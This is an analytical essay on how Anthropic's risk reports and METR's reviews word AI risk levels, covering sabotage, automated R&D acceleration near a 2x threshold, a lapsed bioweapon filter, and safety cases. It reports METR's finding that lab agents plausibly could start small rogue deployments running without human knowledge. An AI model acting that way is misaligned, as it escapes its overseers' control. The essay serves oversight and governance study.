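In the same review, METR suggested that Anthropic spell out which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be different or wrong. This would help decision-makers more than a finer scale, because a manager could watch for that evidence instead of waiting for the next rating.

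In March 2026, METR accepted the rating for Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, but thought several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability.

Those quiet weeks are weak evidence about catastrophes. If a model had a 10% chance of causing one each year, four weeks would pass without one about 99% of the time. Sabotage might also cause damage much later. The weeks are better evidence about smaller incidents, which would probably come first, so METR was right to give the quiet weeks some weight. But Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model, so whether the release was a sound decision depends on what other evidence would have supported the rating that day.

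The gap was wider for automated R&D, the risk that AI takes over research in some field, leading to a catastrophe. In May 2026, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

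Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and one missing answer had been counted as negative. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections, still found the support inadequate.

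So the report used "very low" for two conclusions, one that METR thought the report mostly supported and one that METR thought it did not support. If the phrase refers only to likelihood, both ratings were right. But a board member who took it to mean "we have shown that this is unlikely" would have been wrong about the second conclusion. US intelligence analysts have to state likelihood and confidence separately for this reason.

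### How uncertainty changed "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades its claims in its section headings. It rates one kind of misalignment "very unlikely", the expected harm from another kind "low", and some harms "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the report's section of definitions, but the definitions discussed in that post are for kinds of misalignment, not for the grades.

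As thezvi explains, Anthropic splits each part of the risk into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. The formula multiplies these quantities, but Anthropic's report gives them in words, not numbers. If "likely to be mitigated" meant 55–80%, as in US intelligence reports, 20–45% of the harm would remain. A reader who took it to mean 95% would expect only 5% to remain and would get a product four to nine times smaller.

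Anthropic's claims led to a rating of "very low" for the pathways it covered. The company still rated the risk "only low due to increased uncertainty", according to the passage that thezvi quotes. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The two explanations are consistent if the incidents made Anthropic less sure of its argument.

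There is a good case for letting doubt raise the rating, because doubt can raise the overall risk even when the model has not changed. In the earlier example of a developer that put its yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million, the overall risk would rise about fiftyfold if reviewers' confidence fell from 99.99% to 99%.

When a risk rating changes, the company needs to know whether the model has become more dangerous or the argument for its safety has become weaker. A more dangerous model may need stronger safeguards or less access to important systems, while better tests might restore the old rating if the argument has weakened. A rating of "low" fits both situations, so anyone choosing between those responses has to find the explanation in a 186-page report.

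Anthropic may also have had a simpler reason for the higher rating. It separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and thezvi points out that the overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts. That holds whatever the two grades mean, as long as Anthropic uses them consistently. Thezvi supports the overall rating of "low" but rejects the claim that the company's list of eight pathways is sufficient, because ruling out eight foreseen dangers does little to rule out an unforeseen one.

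It is hard to tell whether the change affected any decision. Axios reports that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model, Model 2, but was not slowing development broadly. Thezvi suggests that the company might have withheld Model 2 because it was specialised for internal work, was too dangerous, or might speed up other developers if released. Of these reasons, only the danger has much to do with a risk rating.

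The August report also disclosed a gap that readers could not have inferred from any adjective. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for 11 months, until April 2026. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. The gap resembles the one in the invented chatbot, whose filter was switched off for vetted customers. A test of how often the filters block dangerous requests would have missed Anthropic's gap, because the filters did not cover those chats. Checking the logs against a published list of the routes on which the filters were supposed to run would have been more likely to expose it.

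### A claim with a number in it

For automated R&D, Anthropic had something closer to a limit. One of its thresholds would be reached when AI progress was twice as fast as before AI assistance. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. It also said the company might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by then. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public wording with the private version of the report that METR saw. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding 2 overall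 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The measured factor of 1.97 was below the threshold of 2, but the measurement was far too imprecise for a difference of 0.03 to matter. Anthropic privately put the chance that the true factor was above 2 at somewhat under a half, whereas "not yet" suggests that the chance was close to zero. A regulator who saw the private wording would have known to prepare for the threshold, while the public wording gave a reason to wait.

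This dispute was still more productive than the ones about "very low", where METR could only agree or disagree. Here it could compare an estimate with a stated threshold and explain why the public sentence was misleading. Crossing a threshold also doesn't have to mean that the risk is high, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed, but agreed that the risk was low.

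METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its own estimate of the acceleration. As Brinsa reports, most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. These wide ranges show readers that the available evidence cannot settle whether the factor was above or below 2.

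Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that people would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The terms of each review therefore matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's agreement is weaker evidence when it has read only one document than when it has had months of access to internal data and staff.

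### What "plausibly" commits an evaluator to

METR faces the same choice of words in its own assessments. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

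"Plausibly" in METR's sentence could mean a yearly chance of 1% or 0.01%, and the official word scales don't distinguish between these either. A government might set up an inspection programme if the chance were 1% but not if it were 0.01%, and it could not tell from the sentence which it faced.

METR could answer that "plausibly" describes the evidence, and means that the assessors could not rule the possibility out, not that they estimated how often it would happen. This is enough for some decisions. For example, a company that learns its monitoring cannot rule out a small incident has a reason to improve the monitoring, whatever the exact probability. But it is not enough for deciding how much to spend, or whether to fix this problem before another one.

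"Highly robust" is the more useful half of the conclusion because it concerns how bad an incident could get. METR also expected the possible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. Decision-makers can therefore estimate when this rating will be out of date, which they can't do for "very low".

The conditions of the exercise also affect how much readers should trust the wording. The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and METR did not mark every redaction. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. It stands by its conclusions and is unusually open about these limits.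 A commenter on the published summary argued that the limits are inherent in voluntary evaluation, because the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

### Reasons for leaving numbers out

Commercial secrecy is the reason developers give most directly. Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted by Brinsa, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for hiding training metrics but a poor one for hiding a risk estimate, since "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year" would hardly help a competitor build a better model.

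Uncertainty is a stronger reason not to give a single figure. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. A range would have shown this uncertainty, which a single figure would have hidden, and METR published a range for the pace of research. The probability of a catastrophe is harder to estimate because there is no record of past cases, so a range might cover several powers of ten. Even a range that wide would be useful to a board if all of it lay above the risk the board could accept.

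Anthropic also wants room to change its methods. In the February 2026 version of its scaling policy, it says it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument for safety. It concedes that one organisation's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

The same policy moved away from the idea of an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic says the previous version committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. The company now sees this as a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on several developers and one company's restraint may achieve little. That may be right about the total risk, but when a company publishes a risk estimate without an acceptable level, readers must decide for themselves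 whether the estimate is tolerable. If the estimate is only "low", they have very little information for that decision.

### Risk reports or safety cases

Advocates of risk reports think the benefits outweigh the missing limit. They want a developer to publish the evidence for and against danger, including incidents and broken commitments, but don't insist on a stated level of risk.

Advocates worry mainly that people writing safety cases look for evidence of safety, a concern Nancy Leveson raised, and they expect this tendency to be worse at a company that would go ahead anyway. They also doubt that developers will produce safety cases strong enough to address the worst risks. If so, outsiders would learn more from the underlying evidence than from the argument. Experts disagree deeply about AI risk, and evidence is useful to all of them, whereas an argument is useful mainly to those who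 share its assumptions.

The opposing view is that the developer should carry the burden of proof. Failing to show that a system is safe is a reason to stop under a safety case, whereas sparse evidence may look reassuring in a risk report, and the company controls what evidence anyone collects. Advocates of risk reports agree that the burden should fall on developers, but they expect that if safety cases were required, developers would write bad ones and carry on. They suggest that a developer could include a safety case in its risk report for reviewers to criticise, and should say openly when it can no longer make a convincing one.

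Anthropic's reports offer some support to each side. Thezvi was sceptical at first but came to value the reports because they disclosed alarming facts that the company did not have to reveal. An author trying to prove safety might have been tempted to leave out the 11-month gap in the filters, for example. But in the automated R&D report, Anthropic also drew a firm conclusion from evidence that METR found inadequate, and nothing in the format required the company to withdraw it.

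Another advantage of risk reports is that developers can publish them at regular intervals, whereas they usually tie a safety case to a product launch. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 internally although the company had no plans to release it, so a safety case required only at launch would never have covered it. A rule requiring a safety case before internal use could fix this. Safety cases would also compare better with risk reports if a regulator read them and could halt development when one failed, because developers would then have more reason to write a good one.

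### What would change the decision

Other developers also express the key judgement in qualitative terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying a model with a capability it classes as High. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) allows general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. Both frameworks are more specific about the capabilities that trigger a review than about the result that would fail it. Neither ties "sufficiently" or "adequate" to a probability of harm.

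The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to explain more of their reasoning in advance. Signing is voluntary and is a way to show compliance with the AI Act. For each serious risk, a signatory normally defines measurable tiers, based at least on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain how it will use these tiers to decide whether each risk and the total risk are acceptable, and it must allow a safety margin. The Code lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. It also allows risk estimates in words such as "moderate", so a signatory could comply without publishing any probabilities.

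A practical test of any of these wordings is to ask which new finding would oblige someone to act differently.

| Wording | Finding that would change the decision |
|---|---|
| "Very low, but not completely negligible" (Bowman and colleagues) | Unclear, because they set no level in advance |
| "Not yet by a factor of 2" (Anthropic) | An estimate of 2 or more |
| "Plausibly" able to start a rogue deployment, but not a highly robust one (METR) | Evidence that agents could make one highly robust, though METR cannot oblige a company to respond |
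| "Sufficiently minimize" (OpenAI) | Whatever persuades OpenAI's own decision-makers that the safeguards fall short |
| An unacceptable tier under the EU Code | A measurement that puts the model in that tier, or within the safety margin |

The second and fifth rows are the easiest to act on, and both depend on a developer keeping to a threshold after a model reaches it. Thezvi expects developers to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic's August report revised the thresholds for automated R&D and for biological and chemical weapons. Revising a badly drawn threshold can be sensible, and thezvi doesn't object to every change, but wants much stronger justification when a decision is already pending. A board could adopt that rule with little effort by requiring the people who set a threshold to write down, before the next model is tested,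 what evidence would justify changing it.
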